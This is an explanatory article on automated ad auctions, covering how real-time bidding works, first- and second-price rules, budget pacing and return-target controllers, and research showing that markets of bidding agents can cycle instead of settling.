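# Automated ad auctions as a real-world test of how many AI agents behave in one market

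## How are ads sold by automated auction?

In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells advertising space. It accounts for most ads people see on websites, in phone apps and on streaming television, and the software usually holds a separate auction for each ad it shows. The unit on sale is the impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. Buyers and sellers quote prices per thousand impressions, or CPM (cost per mille), so an ad at $5 CPM costs half a cent to show once.

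Each impression sells for a small sum, but impressions are auctioned one at a time because their value differs a great deal from one person to the next. PPC Land, a trade publication, points out that even on a single website a buyer will value some impressions more than others. Someone who left running shoes in a shop's online basket yesterday is worth far more to that shop than the next visitor to the same page. The price can reflect that difference only if the auction happens after the person arrives and before the page finishes loading, which is too fast for any human buyer. Advertisers therefore use bidding agents, programs that set bids from a stated goal and constraints. Agents working for rival firms compete in these auctions all day, and few other markets bring together so many autonomous agents with different owners.

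### From page load to ad

Suppose a reader opens a news site, whose owner is called the publisher. As the page loads, its code reports an empty ad slot to an ad exchange, an online marketplace that auctions impressions in real time. Google runs one of the major exchanges and documents the steps that follow.

The exchange first sends a bid request, a short message describing the impression. According to Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)*, the request includes the page's address, the reader's location and IP address, an encrypted cookie ID that can link the reader to earlier visits, and any limits the publisher has set on which ads may appear. Most recipients are demand-side platforms (DSPs), firms or systems that bid in many auctions on behalf of advertisers. A DSP can tell the exchange in advance to send only requests from certain regions or times of day, and can cap the number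 it receives per second.

The DSP then adds any data it already has about the reader and, as Google describes it, picks one advertiser from among its clients. A first round of competition can therefore take place inside the DSP, before any bid reaches the exchange. The DSP replies with a bid in CPM and the ad itself, or with an empty bid if no client wants this reader. All of this takes around 100 milliseconds.

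According to Google's developer guide *Real-time Bidding*, bidders have between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to reply, depending on the format and the type of auction, and the exchange ignores later replies. The limit covers the time from when Google sends the request to when it receives the reply, including travel over the network. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* allows a bidder to miss the deadline on at most 2% of requests at a given location. A DSP that wants to reach readers on both coasts of the United States will usually need servers on both coasts. If a bidder's replies start arriving late, Google's system cuts the flow of requests to it within minutes and restores the flow when the replies speed up.

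The exchange compares the bids that arrived in time, and the highest bidder's ad loads into the slot. The exchange also tells the winner the price, which the winner may not know until then.

### Two payment rules

Say three bids come in, at $6, $4 and $3 CPM. The $6 bidder wins under either of the common payment rules. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, $6 CPM, or 0.6 cents for one impression. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the next-highest bid, $4 CPM, or 0.4 cents. Some exchanges added a cent to the second price. In MediaPost's example, a bidder who offers $2 beats one who offers $1 and pays $1.01. The exchange takes its fee out of the payment and the publisher gets the rest.

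A seller can also set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. With a reserve of $5, the second-price winner pays $5 instead of $4, while the first-price winner still pays $6. With a reserve of $7, the impression goes unsold under both rules.

The most profitable bid depends on whether the auction is second-price or first-price. If an impression is worth exactly $6 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $4, the bidder can simply bid $6 in a second-price auction. Bidding $5 would leave the price at $4, bidding $3.50 would lose an impression worth having, and bidding $8 would risk paying more than $6 if a rival bid $7. In a first-price auction, a $6 bid wins but leaves no profit. The bidder would like to bid $4.01, just enough to win, but it can't see the $4 bid, so it has to guess how far below $6 it can safely go. Bidding below true value in this way is called bid shading.

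For years most exchanges used the second-price rule. Sellers noticed that the second-highest bid was often far below the highest, so they raised reserve prices to close the gap. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reports that advertisers found those reserves opaque and suspected manipulation. Exchanges began to move away from second-price auctions in 2017, when several tested or adopted the first-price rule. Google was the last major exchange to follow, according to AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction*. In May 2019, Google's product director gave part of the reason in *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (Bigler, 2019), which noted that a single ad could pass through two different auctions under the old arrangement.

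In *September 2019* (2019), Google told firms that bid on its exchange that it had moved from second-price to first-price auctions as of 25 September, keeping 3% or less of traffic on the old rule for monitoring. For buyers whose software could not yet shade its own bids, Google offered a service that translated the bids for them, and planned to end it in early 2020. By mid-December, Google (2019) had finished monitoring and the first-price rule covered all of the exchange's traffic. Some smaller exchanges kept second-price auctions. It is hard to tell how the switch affected prices, because exchanges moved at different times and much else in the market was changing.

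### Equilibrium, learning and regret

Economists work out how far a bidder should shade its bid below its value by finding an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder gains by changing its own rule alone. In a standard textbook case, each of three bidders knows only its own value and that the other two values are random draws, with every amount between zero and some ceiling equally likely. The equilibrium rule in a first-price auction is then to bid two-thirds of one's value. Bidders with values of $6, $4 and $3 would bid $4, $2.67 and $2, and the winner would pay $4.

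That is also the second-price result. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but under the textbook assumptions the two rules bring the seller the same revenue on average, which is known as the revenue equivalence theorem. Bichler and colleagues argue that ad auctions break these assumptions in two ways. The agents do not know how rivals' values are distributed, or even how many rivals they face, so they cannot work out an equilibrium in advance. Many agents also pursue a return on spending instead of profit. Bichler and colleagues calculate that second-price auctions earn the seller more when agents pursue a return on spending and there is little competition.

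An agent that cannot calculate the right bid has to find it by trial and error. A learning agent does this by trying different bids, recording what it won and paid, and shifting toward the bids that did well.

The usual measure of such an agent's performance is regret, which is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose an agent values every impression at $6 CPM in first-price auctions where the best rival bid is always $4 CPM. Over a thousand impressions, it bids $5 CPM each time, wins them all, pays $5 in total and comes out $1 ahead. If it had bid $4.01 throughout, it would have come out $1.99 ahead, so its regret is 99 cents.

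Designers want regret per auction to shrink toward zero as the number of auctions grows. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), covers several algorithms that are proven to achieve this when market conditions stay statistically stable. The total regret of these algorithms grows at most with the square root of the number of auctions. When the number of auctions quadruples, the upper limit on total regret doubles, so the limit on average regret per auction halves.

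A low regret score describes one agent's performance against what its rivals did. A group of low-regret agents will not necessarily settle into an equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues note that learning algorithms in games can cycle or behave chaotically.

### From bids to goals

Advertisers once set bids by hand. In search advertising, as Aggarwal and colleagues describe, they entered a separate bid for each group of keywords and revised it as results came in. The first step toward automation was budget optimization, in which the advertiser chooses keywords and a daily budget, and an agent bids to get as many clicks as possible within that budget.

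Newer products let advertisers specify the result they want. With a target CPA (cost per acquisition), a shop might tell its agent to pay $20 per sale. The target applies to the average, so the agent may spend $35 on one sale if other sales cost less than $20. Target ROAS (return on ad spend) suits sellers whose sales differ in size. A furniture shop that asks for $4 of revenue per dollar of advertising is in effect willing to spend $100 to sell a $400 armchair and $3.75 to sell a $15 cushion. Both targets are forms of what researchers call a return-on-spend (RoS) constraint, which requires the value an agent wins to be at least a set multiple of what it pays. The agent converts the target into a bid for each impression, typically by scaling its estimate of the impression's value.

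An agent with these instructions differs from the textbook profit-seeking bidder. Its task is usually to win as much value as it can within the limits, with no credit for unspent money. There are practical reasons for this. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that many advertisers find it difficult to put a dollar value on a click or a sign-up, which they would need to do to calculate profit. Bichler and colleagues stress that the advertiser gives the DSP a campaign budget, does not expect any of it back, and compares DSPs by the return they achieve.

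### Open exchanges and closed platforms

The chain described so far, from publisher through exchange to competing DSPs, is called the open exchange. Its bidders belong to different firms, run different software and cannot see one another's code.

On a closed platform, such as Google Search, Meta's social networks or Amazon's shopping site, one company owns the ad space, runs the auction and usually operates the bidding agents as well. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, describe such a system from the advertiser's side in *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising*. The advertiser uses the platform's interface to choose an objective, such as clicks or purchases, and enter its limits. The platform then assigns it an agent, which predicts how likely each user is to click or buy and bids accordingly. Later the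 advertiser can check its total spending, impressions and clicks, along with its average costs, and adjust the settings.

Xing and colleagues assume that the platform can calculate what each impression is worth to each advertiser, because it holds the data on how users behave. In their model, the advertiser's only private information is its budget and its target. The Keyword reports that OpenAI is expanding ads in ChatGPT, a newer place to advertise. ChatGPT resembles the closed platforms at least in that one company controls both the service and the ad space.

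Google does the most to blur the boundary between the two kinds of market, since it owns an exchange (AdX), the software that many publishers use to manage their ad space (DFP) and popular tools for buyers. A US court found in 2025 that Google had unlawfully tied the exchange to the publisher software, but in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up the business. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the ruling, describes the conduct rules that Google must follow for six years. The publisher software must work with rival exchanges as it does with AdX. Google's main buying tool may not steer bids toward AdX unless this serves the return goals that advertisers have set. DV360, Google's platform for large advertisers, is exempt from the orders on data sharing and interoperability. *A US court says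 Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, by contrast, thinks only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem posed by the same conduct.

### The size of the market

The best recent figures are for the United States. The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the accounting firm PwC compiles for the industry's trade body, IAB, puts internet advertising revenue at $294.6 billion in 2025, up 13.9% from 2024. Search brought in $114.2 billion of this. Programmatic sales, which are handled by software, made up $162.4 billion of the remaining $180.4 billion, or about 90%.

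IAB and PwC define programmatic broadly, so their $162.4 billion figure covers more than the open exchange. It also includes private marketplaces where only selected advertisers may bid, fixed-price deals with no auction, and the self-serve systems through which closed platforms sell their own space. IAB and PwC also find that ten companies collected 84.1% of all internet advertising revenue, up from 80.8% a year earlier, which suggests that closed platforms take most of the money.

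Counts of auctions are much less reliable. Bichler and colleagues cite 24.17 billion impressions a day for Google's display network alone, or about 280,000 a second, but the number comes from a marketing website and is several years old. It also counts ads shown rather than auctions. The number of auctions could be higher, since some end without a sale and a publisher may offer the same slot on several exchanges.

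The share of spending under automated bidding is even harder to estimate. Programmatic revenue is a poor proxy because a person can set a fixed bid by hand and let software submit it. Aggarwal and colleagues, who work at Google, describe adoption by advertisers as strong and call the technology critical for many of them, but give no percentage.

### Why the market is a useful test

In ad auctions, and most clearly on the open exchange, the agents have independent owners with conflicting interests, and nobody designed them as a group. Much other research on groups of AI agents uses simulations in which one team writes all the agents and nothing is at stake. Advertisers spend real money, so they have a reason to notice when an agent performs badly and to change its settings or replace it. The same agents also meet repeatedly, often many times a second, so they can adapt to one another and researchers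 get many observations.

The agents also compete for a limited supply of impressions, since there are only so many readers at any moment and only one agent can win each impression. Even a losing bid can raise the winner's price. If the $4 bidder in the second-price example raises its bid to $5, the $6 bidder still wins but pays $5 instead of $4, even though its own bid hasn't changed. Its budget then runs down faster, so it may have to bid less in the afternoon, in which case a third agent will pay less for impressions than it predicted.

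## How does a bidding agent keep to a budget and a target?

An advertiser gives its bidding agent a budget and often a target, such as an average cost of $20 per sale. The agent uses these to set a bid for each impression as it comes up, without knowing how many more will follow or what they will cost. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three tasks: predicting what each impression is worth, forecasting supply and competition, and setting the bids.

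The agent predicts value using a model, trained on the advertiser's past results, that estimates how likely a click is to lead to a sale. If the advertiser will pay $2 per sale and the model puts the chance at 5%, the click is worth 10 cents. If the model wrongly puts the chance at 10%, both the estimated value and the bid double. Aggarwal and colleagues note that value models can learn from many advertisers over long periods and tend to be fairly stable. Forecasts of competition can go out of date faster because rivals' agents keep changing their bids, so much of the work of setting bids is correcting them as results come in.

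### The bidding problem

Research on bid setting usually starts from the same problem. The agent chooses its bids to

maximize Σ xⱼvⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ Σ pⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of impression j, xⱼ is 1 if the agent wins it and 0 if not, and pⱼ is what the agent pays. B is the budget and τ is the return the advertiser requires on each dollar, so the second condition is the RoS constraint. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that advertisers like this goal partly because they can check it from their total spending and total sales. To check that an agent had earned the highest possible profit, they would need data on every auction.

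Dividing all values by τ simplifies the RoS constraint, which then requires total value to be at least as large as total payment. For the furniture shop that asks for $4 of revenue per dollar spent, an impression with 20 cents of expected revenue then counts as 5 cents.

Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with four impressions in second-price auctions, shown here in cents.

| Impression | Value | Top rival bid | Price per cent of value |
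|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |

If the agent bids its true values, it wins A and B, paying 7 cents for 8 cents of value. That would be ideal for a bidder seeking profit, but this agent gains nothing from the cent left over. If it multiplies every value by 7/6, its bid for C rises to about 8.17 cents and it wins C as well, paying 15 cents in total for 15 cents of value. It loses a cent on C and covers the loss with the cent it saved on A and B. To win D too, it would need a multiplier above 2, and it would then pay 25 cents for 20 cents of value, which breaks the constraint.

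A single bid multiplier works here because the winner of a second-price auction pays the top rival bid. An agent that bids m times the value therefore wins whenever the price for each cent of value, shown in the last column of the table, is below m. Choosing m sets a cut-off in that column, and the agent buys everything below it. When each impression is tiny compared with the total, the best possible plan is to buy the best bargains first and stop at the limit.

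A single multiplier can miss the best purchase when items are large relative to the budget. Suppose an agent has a budget of $10 and can buy one item worth $6 for $5 or another worth $10 for $10. The second is the better purchase because it is worth more, but any multiplier high enough to win it also wins the first, and the budget can't cover both. Ad impressions are usually too small for this to matter much. Paes Leme and colleagues add that a single multiplier has a proven approximation guarantee even with larger items and does much better than the guarantee in practice.

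With both a budget and a return target, the agent still needs only one multiplier. Aggarwal and colleagues derive it from two shadow prices, each of which measures how much more value the agent could win if one limit were slightly looser. Write c for the most the agent may pay on average per unit of value, r for the shadow price of the return target and b for that of the budget. The bid is then

value × (1 + c·r) / (r + b)

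If only the budget matters, r is zero and the multiplier is 1/b. For example, if an extra dollar of budget would bring in $2 of value, the multiplier is one half, so the agent passes over anything that returns less than $2 per dollar. If only the return target matters, the multiplier is c + 1/r. This is higher than c because the target limits only the average price.

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with the right shadow prices, this formula wins the best possible set of impressions in any auction where a bidder maximizes profit by bidding its true value. The proof covers second-price auctions but not first-price ones. In a first-price version of the example, a multiplier of 7/6 would miss the target because the bidder would pay 17.5 cents for 15 cents of value. The highest multiplier that meets the target is 1, which wins A and B for 8 cents, but separate bids just above 4.5 and 2.5 cents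 would win them for about 7. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that the best first-price strategy can be an arbitrarily complicated mapping from values to bids.

Many agents in first-price auctions use a multiplier anyway. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) suggests one reason is that an outside agent bidding on a closed platform often can't see the platform's estimates of who will click. The agent can submit only one number, which the platform multiplies by its estimate for each user.

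### Correcting the multiplier

The right multiplier depends on prices that the agent learns only as the day goes on, so it starts with a guess and adjusts. With a return target, it raises the multiplier while value exceeds payment, since there is room to buy more, and lowers it when payment exceeds value. In Paes Leme and colleagues' model, the multiplier m changes at a rate equal to the slack:

dm/dt = U(m)

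where U(m) is the value won minus the payment. In the example, a multiplier of 1 leaves a cent of slack, so m rises. Once it passes 8/7 and the agent wins C, the slack is zero and m stops.

Because the multiplier moves by exactly the amount of slack, the total slack over any period equals the change in the multiplier. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 3, the total overshoot can never exceed 3, so the average overshoot shrinks toward zero as the campaign runs longer. This holds even if the multiplier never settles, so an agent can meet its target on average while its bids keep swinging. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish whether bids would ever settle in a market full of such agents.

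A bidding agent can keep to a budget with a feedback controller, which works on the same principle as a thermostat. Ad systems often use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It compares what the agent just spent with a target, usually the budget divided by the expected number of auctions. The difference is the error, and the controller adjusts the bid based on the latest error, the sum of past errors and the change since the previous error.

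Companies adopted PID controllers for budgets without any proof of how well they would do. *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bounds by linking the controllers to mirror descent, a known family of optimization methods. Like gradient descent, mirror descent looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, but it can measure its steps differently, for example in percentages instead of fixed amounts. Here the function gives an upper limit on what the agent could have earned for each shadow price on the budget, and the right shadow price is the one where that limit is lowest. The function's slope at each step is the controller's error, which is the target spend minus the actual spend. Every correction is therefore a step downhill, and with well-chosen step sizes, total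 regret grows only with the square root of the number of auctions.

Balseiro and colleagues also find that if the controller gives equal weight to all past errors, the shadow price swings back and forth without settling. Giving more weight to recent errors dampens the swings. In their simulations, controllers that combined the latest error with this weighted history performed best, but the strongest proven guarantee is for the simplest type, which uses only the latest error.

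The best-known rule for budgets is adaptive pacing, which Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur analyzed for second-price auctions in 2019. As Gaitonde and colleagues set it out, the agent keeps a number μ, which starts at zero, and bids its value divided by 1 + μ, or its remaining budget if that is smaller. After each auction it makes the update

μ ← μ − ε(ρ − z)

where ρ is the budget per auction, z is what the agent just paid and ε is the step size. The agent also keeps μ between zero and a fixed ceiling.

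Suppose the budget is $100 for 10,000 auctions, so ρ is 1 cent, and ε is 0.01 with money measured in cents. If the agent wins its first auction for 3 cents, μ rises from 0 to 0.02 and the agent bids about 2% less for the next impression of the same value. If it then loses, z is zero and μ falls to 0.01. At a price of 3 cents, the rises and falls in μ balance when the agent wins one auction in three, which is also the rate that makes the budget last exactly to the end.

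Balseiro and Gur proved the same square-root limit on regret for this rule when conditions are statistically stable. Their proof relied on restrictive assumptions about values and prices, which later work relaxed. Gaitonde and colleagues extended the analysis to first-price auctions and proved a weaker bound, that regret grows no faster than the number of auctions to the power 3/4. They compare the agent only with fixed multipliers, so an agent can satisfy their bound and still do worse than a more flexible first-price strategy.

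An agent that also has a return target must track a second shadow price. Aggarwal and colleagues report that running the budget and target controllers one after the other, with no coordination, can perform badly and break the constraints. With a little coordination, the two controllers do about as well as a single joint system.

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) covers several alternatives to PID control. One is model predictive control, which estimates how spending responds to the bid and then chooses the bid that should produce the desired spending. Chen refers readers to the research literature for generative methods, such as those based on diffusion models. Researchers train these models on records of past campaigns to generate a whole sequence of bids. That could help with regular patterns such as the daily traffic cycle, but a new rival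 or an unusual day may create market conditions very different from those in the records.

### Pacing by sitting out

An agent can also make a budget last by throttling, which means skipping some auctions at random without changing its bids. *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) lists Facebook, Google and LinkedIn among the companies that have used it.

An agent that skips auctions at random misses cheap impressions as well as expensive ones. Suppose 600 impressions are each worth 5 cents to an advertiser. Half cost 2 cents and half cost 4 cents, so buying them all would take $18, but the budget is $6. A throttling agent enters a third of the auctions and wins about 200 impressions. An agent that instead halves its bids to 2.5 cents wins all 300 of the cheap ones for the same $6. In second-price auctions with steady rival bids, scaling down all bids by the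 same multiplier is the best way for a profit-seeking advertiser to manage a budget.

Throttling still has practical advantages. A platform can use it for advertisers who haven't agreed to let software change their bids. In a first-price auction, it also keeps the price of each click constant, since the bid doesn't change. Chen and colleagues stress that throttling produces better data, because an agent that lowers its bids mostly wins users its model already rates as likely to click, while a throttling agent sees a more representative sample. Skipping auctions at random also makes it easier to estimate how many sales the ads caused.

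Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* says the company's standard method is to enter an ad into every relevant auction and adjust the bid over the day. Advertisers can switch this off for events such as a flash sale. The ad then competes at its maximum bid and may use up its budget well before the day ends.

### Late and outdated information

A controller adjusts bids based on the sales measured so far, but sales often come in late. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, note that a conversion, such as a purchase, may come hours or weeks after the user first interacts with the ad. Suppose an agent with a target of $20 per sale spends $100 on ads that will eventually bring five sales, but only two have come in so far. The measured cost is $50 per sale, so the agent cuts its bids even though it is on target.

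*LDACP* (2024) reports how long conversions take on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform whose system adjusts bids about every ten minutes. For one type of app campaign, the median time from impression to conversion was 46 minutes, but the slowest tenth of conversions took more than 46 hours. For live-stream ads, the slowest tenth took more than three days. An agent that counts only the conversions recorded so far bids too cautiously, especially early in a campaign, and may never win enough impressions to find out that its ads work. *LDACP* proposes predicting the conversions still to come and setting bids accordingly.

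Information about the budget can also be out of date. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (2026) simulates a system that holds auctions on users' own devices, where each device has only a delayed copy of a campaign's remaining budget. Average overspending was 18% with a delay of one time step, 50% with two, 190% with five and 479% with ten. A ten-step delay was a tenth of the simulated period. One safeguard blocked any sale that cost more than the balance shown on the device. This eliminated overspending when there was no delay, but it can't when the balance is old, because many devices may be spending the same money. The simulated budgets were tight, and looser ones reduced overspending but didn't eliminate it at long delays.

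Traffic also changes over the day. Suppose twice as many impressions are available per hour in the evening as at noon, at the same prices. An agent with a fixed hourly spending target will start to spend twice as fast, then cut its multiplier and turn down impressions it would have bought at noon for the same price. A better plan lets spending rise with traffic, and Chen's guide sets a separate target for each 15 minutes. The agent still depends on a forecast, which a big news event can make wrong. Advertisers can also disrupt a campaign by changing its budget. Meta warns that each change forces its system to learn a new best bid, and recommends at most two or three changes a day.

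### Steps that are too large

Even with good information, an agent can overcorrect. It cuts its bids too far, finds that it is underspending, raises them too far and repeats the cycle. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) reports this behavior in live auctions at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The ads studied had small budgets and large audiences, and for such ads a slight change in the multiplier can cause a large change in spending.

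Apparaju and colleagues tested a new controller that made large adjustments when spending was far from the plan and small ones when it was close. In the controller's standard form, pacing error, the average gap between actual and planned spending, was 88% larger than under Snap's existing system. Spending surged above the plan, collapsed and surged again. The researchers then averaged spending over the last 20 updates to smooth the signal, but pacing error rose to 173% above the existing system's because the controller was now reacting to old data.

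Shrinking the steps worked better. Once spending had settled, pacing error was 13% lower than under the existing system and the multiplier varied 54% less. But campaigns took nearly half a day to settle and underspent badly until then, which could cancel out the benefit for an ad that runs for a single day. Apparaju and colleagues suggest switching between large and small steps according to the size of the error, but they had not yet built such a system. They tested only one platform's most sensitive campaigns and report no margins of error.

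### The spend-or-save dilemma

Better engineering can't solve every pacing problem, because an agent has to decide how much to spend before it knows what later impressions will be worth. Suppose an agent has $50 and will see 100 impressions, each priced at $1. The first 50 are worth $2 each. The last 50 will be worth either $4 each or nothing, and the agent can't tell which in advance. If it spends everything early and the later impressions are worth $4 each, it gets $100 of value when it could have had $200. If it saves everything and they are worthless, it gets nothing when it could have had $100.

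Splitting the money evenly leaves the agent $50 short of the best fixed multiplier in both cases, and any other split leaves it further behind in one of them. With 100 times as many impressions and 100 times the budget, the shortfall is 100 times as large, so regret per impression never shrinks. Researchers call this the spend-or-save dilemma. Because of it, no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret against an adversary, a hypothetical opponent who picks the values and prices that hurt the agent most.

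Real markets change in ways that past data can't predict, though the changes usually aren't meant to hurt an advertiser. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that hold even in the worst case. Gaitonde and colleagues compare the agent with a sequence of multipliers that would result in spending exactly the planned amount, on average, in every auction. The agent can stay close to this sequence as long as its multipliers don't change too much over time.

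Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, allow more freedom. They start with a spending plan and compare the agent with a set of F strategies that stay near it. D is the largest gap, at any moment, between what a strategy has spent and what the plan would have spent by then. Over T auctions, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of (√T + D)√(log F), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If D is small compared with T, regret per auction still approaches zero as T grows. In the example above, a strategy that spends everything in the first half is $25 ahead of an even plan at the midpoint. That gap grows in proportion to the number of impressions, so the guarantee is of no use against such a strategy.

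Braverman and colleagues also assume that the agent learns after each round what every alternative would have earned. In many ad auctions, a bidder sees only its own result, so agents in practice may not achieve the same bound.

### How far daily spending can exceed the budget

Platforms let their agents spend more on some days and less on others by treating a daily budget as an average. According to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, a ChatGPT campaign can spend up to twice its daily budget in one day and up to seven times that budget from Sunday through Saturday. An advertiser who enters $100 could pay $200 on Monday, but no more than $700 over the full week. If the advertiser changes the budget during the day, the limit for that day is twice the highest amount entered. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad budgets lose fixed daily caps* (2026), OpenAI introduced daily budgets as fixed caps on May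 22, 2026 and replaced them with averages nine weeks later.

Meta also limits weekly spending to seven times the daily budget. It used to let spending on a single day exceed the daily budget by 25%, and Social Media Today reports that it raised this to 75%. The limits are higher for advertisers who let groups of ads share part of their budgets. In an example from Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, a group with a $10 daily budget can borrow $2 a day from other groups. The 75% allowance then applies to $12, so the group can spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week.

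Google uses a longer period, a month. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* sets the limit at twice the daily budget on any one day and 30.4 times the daily budget over a month, because the average month has 30.4 days. A campaign could use up its monthly allowance in a little over 15 days. Google credits the advertiser for any cost above the monthly limit, but advertisers can't opt out of the daily variation. Campaigns that pay only for conversions have no daily limit, and Google warns in *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* that some other campaign types may have different limits.

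On June 1, 2026, Google kept these limits the same but changed how it applies them to campaigns that run only on certain days of the week. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget that runs on 20 days of the month, Google used to aim to spend $2,000. It now aims to spend the full monthly limit of $3,040, or $152 for each day the campaign runs. If the campaign runs on only 10 days, the daily limit caps spending at $2,000, double the old target of $1,000. Google says advertisers don't need to do anything unless the change affects their spending goals. But an advertiser who still wants to spend $2,000 over 20 days would have to lower the daily budget to about $66.

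## Do many bidding agents settle down?

A bidding agent's multiplier can settle if rival bids follow a steady pattern. But many rival bids come from agents that are also adjusting, and each adjustment changes what someone else pays. Researchers have proved that a market of such agents settles down under certain conditions, but they have also built markets that never settle.

Paes Leme and colleagues study the question with a simple model. The same impressions come up for sale again and again in second-price auctions. Each agent has a return target but no budget, and it knows exactly what every impression is worth to its advertiser. Its multiplier still changes at a rate equal to its slack, but with several agents, the rule for agent i becomes

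dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

because its slack Uᵢ now depends on everyone's multiplier. The market is in equilibrium when every agent's slack is zero, since no multiplier then moves.

### Two agents

Suppose two agents compete for impressions A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 cents and B at 1 cent, and agent 2 has the opposite values. As long as each agent wins its favorite, agent 1 pays agent 2's bid for A, which is m₂ cents, so its slack is 2 − m₂. Agent 2's slack is 2 − m₁. If both multipliers equal 2, neither agent has any slack and the market is in equilibrium.

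That equilibrium is fragile. If m₁ is 1.6 and m₂ is 1.5, the slacks are 0.5 and 0.4, so the agent with the higher multiplier also raises it faster, and the gap widens. Whichever agent started with the higher multiplier ends at 2, and the other ends at 1. The agent at 2 is then on the verge of winning both impressions, for exactly the 3 cents they are worth to it.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two agents always reach some equilibrium, however many impressions they compete for, provided that each impression is a tiny part of the total, so that slack changes smoothly, and that the multipliers don't grow without limit. The proof treats the two multipliers as a point moving on a plane. The point's path can't cross itself, so if it never comes to rest, it must end up going around a loop. But an agent's slack shrinks as its own multiplier rises above 1, so any patch of starting points shrinks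 in area as it moves. The patch inside a loop would have to keep the same area forever, so there can be no loop.

### Three agents in a ring

The proof fails with three agents because their path moves through three dimensions, where it can loop. Paes Leme and colleagues found a small market, with values in cents, in which the path does loop.

| | Impression A | Impression B | Impression C |
|---|---|---|---|
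| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

As long as each agent wins the impression it values at 2 cents, agent 1 pays m₃ cents for A, agent 2 pays m₁ cents for B and agent 3 pays m₂ cents for C. The market is in equilibrium when all three multipliers equal 2. Suppose m₁ then rises to 2.2. Agent 2 now pays 2.2 cents for an impression worth 2 cents, so it lowers m₂. Agent 3 then pays less than 2 cents for C, so it raises m₃. A now costs agent 1 more than 2 cents, so agent 1 lowers m₁.

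The original rise in m₁ has now led agent 1 to lower it. In response, agent 2 raises its multiplier, agent 3 lowers its own and agent 1 raises m₁ again. In this example, small swings grow until they change who wins. If m₁ rises to more than twice m₂, agent 1 also wins B and pays far more than the 1 cent B is worth to it. That uses up agent 1's slack, so it lowers m₁ again.

To avoid ties, Paes Leme and colleagues simulated the market with values that varied randomly around averages in the same two-to-one ratio. They started it from three random sets of multipliers, and all three runs reached the same cycle. Each agent still meets its return target on average, so an advertiser who checks only total sales and spending would not notice the cycle.

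### Longer rings and linked rings

A change in one agent's multiplier pushes the next agent's multiplier in the opposite direction. In a ring of four, the change reverses four times and returns in its original direction, so it reinforces itself. In simulations, such a ring settled into one of two stable states, with high and low multipliers alternating around it. The two-agent market above is the smallest ring with an even number of agents. A ring of five cycled like the ring of three because, after an odd number of reversals, a rise comes back as a fall.

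The same pattern occurs in the repressilator, an artificial network of three genes in which each gene suppresses the next. Paes Leme and colleagues borrowed this design, though the match isn't exact. An agent that raises its multiplier usually hurts its neighbor by raising a price, but it can also help by winning an impression the neighbor was overpaying for.

They then connected nine agents in three linked rings of three. The multipliers oscillated with two periods at once, and because the ratio of the periods was irrational, the combined motion never repeated exactly, a pattern called quasi-periodic.

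The findings for rings come from simulations, but Paes Leme and colleagues also prove two general results. First, a market of such agents can reproduce the motion of any linear dynamical system, including steady oscillations. For example, they construct a market in which two multipliers, plotted against each other, trace a circle. Second, agents can act as logic gates, with a high multiplier standing for 1 and a low one for 0. The market then has a stable equilibrium only if the logical conditions are consistent. If three agents in a ring must each have the opposite value to the next, no set of values meets all three conditions, so the multipliers keep moving. Checking a large logical network for consistency is known to be a hard computing problem, so there is probably no fast general way to tell whether a market has a stable equilibrium.

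### The payment rule

In all these markets, the second-price rule lets one agent's multiplier set another agent's price. Paes Leme and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated market made of two linked rings of three. The winner paid a weighted average of the second-highest bid and its own. For example, with bids of $6 and $4 and a weight of 0.85 on the second-highest bid, the winner would pay $4.30. The multipliers settled only when that weight was below about 0.85. Above that, they never stopped moving, although their range narrowed as the weight fell.

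Paes Leme and colleagues prove that multipliers settle in every market under a pure first-price rule, again assuming that each impression is tiny. An agent with multiplier m pays m times the value of whatever it wins, so its slack is (1 − m) times that value. Whatever rivals do, slack is positive when m is below 1 and negative when m is above 1, so every multiplier moves to 1.

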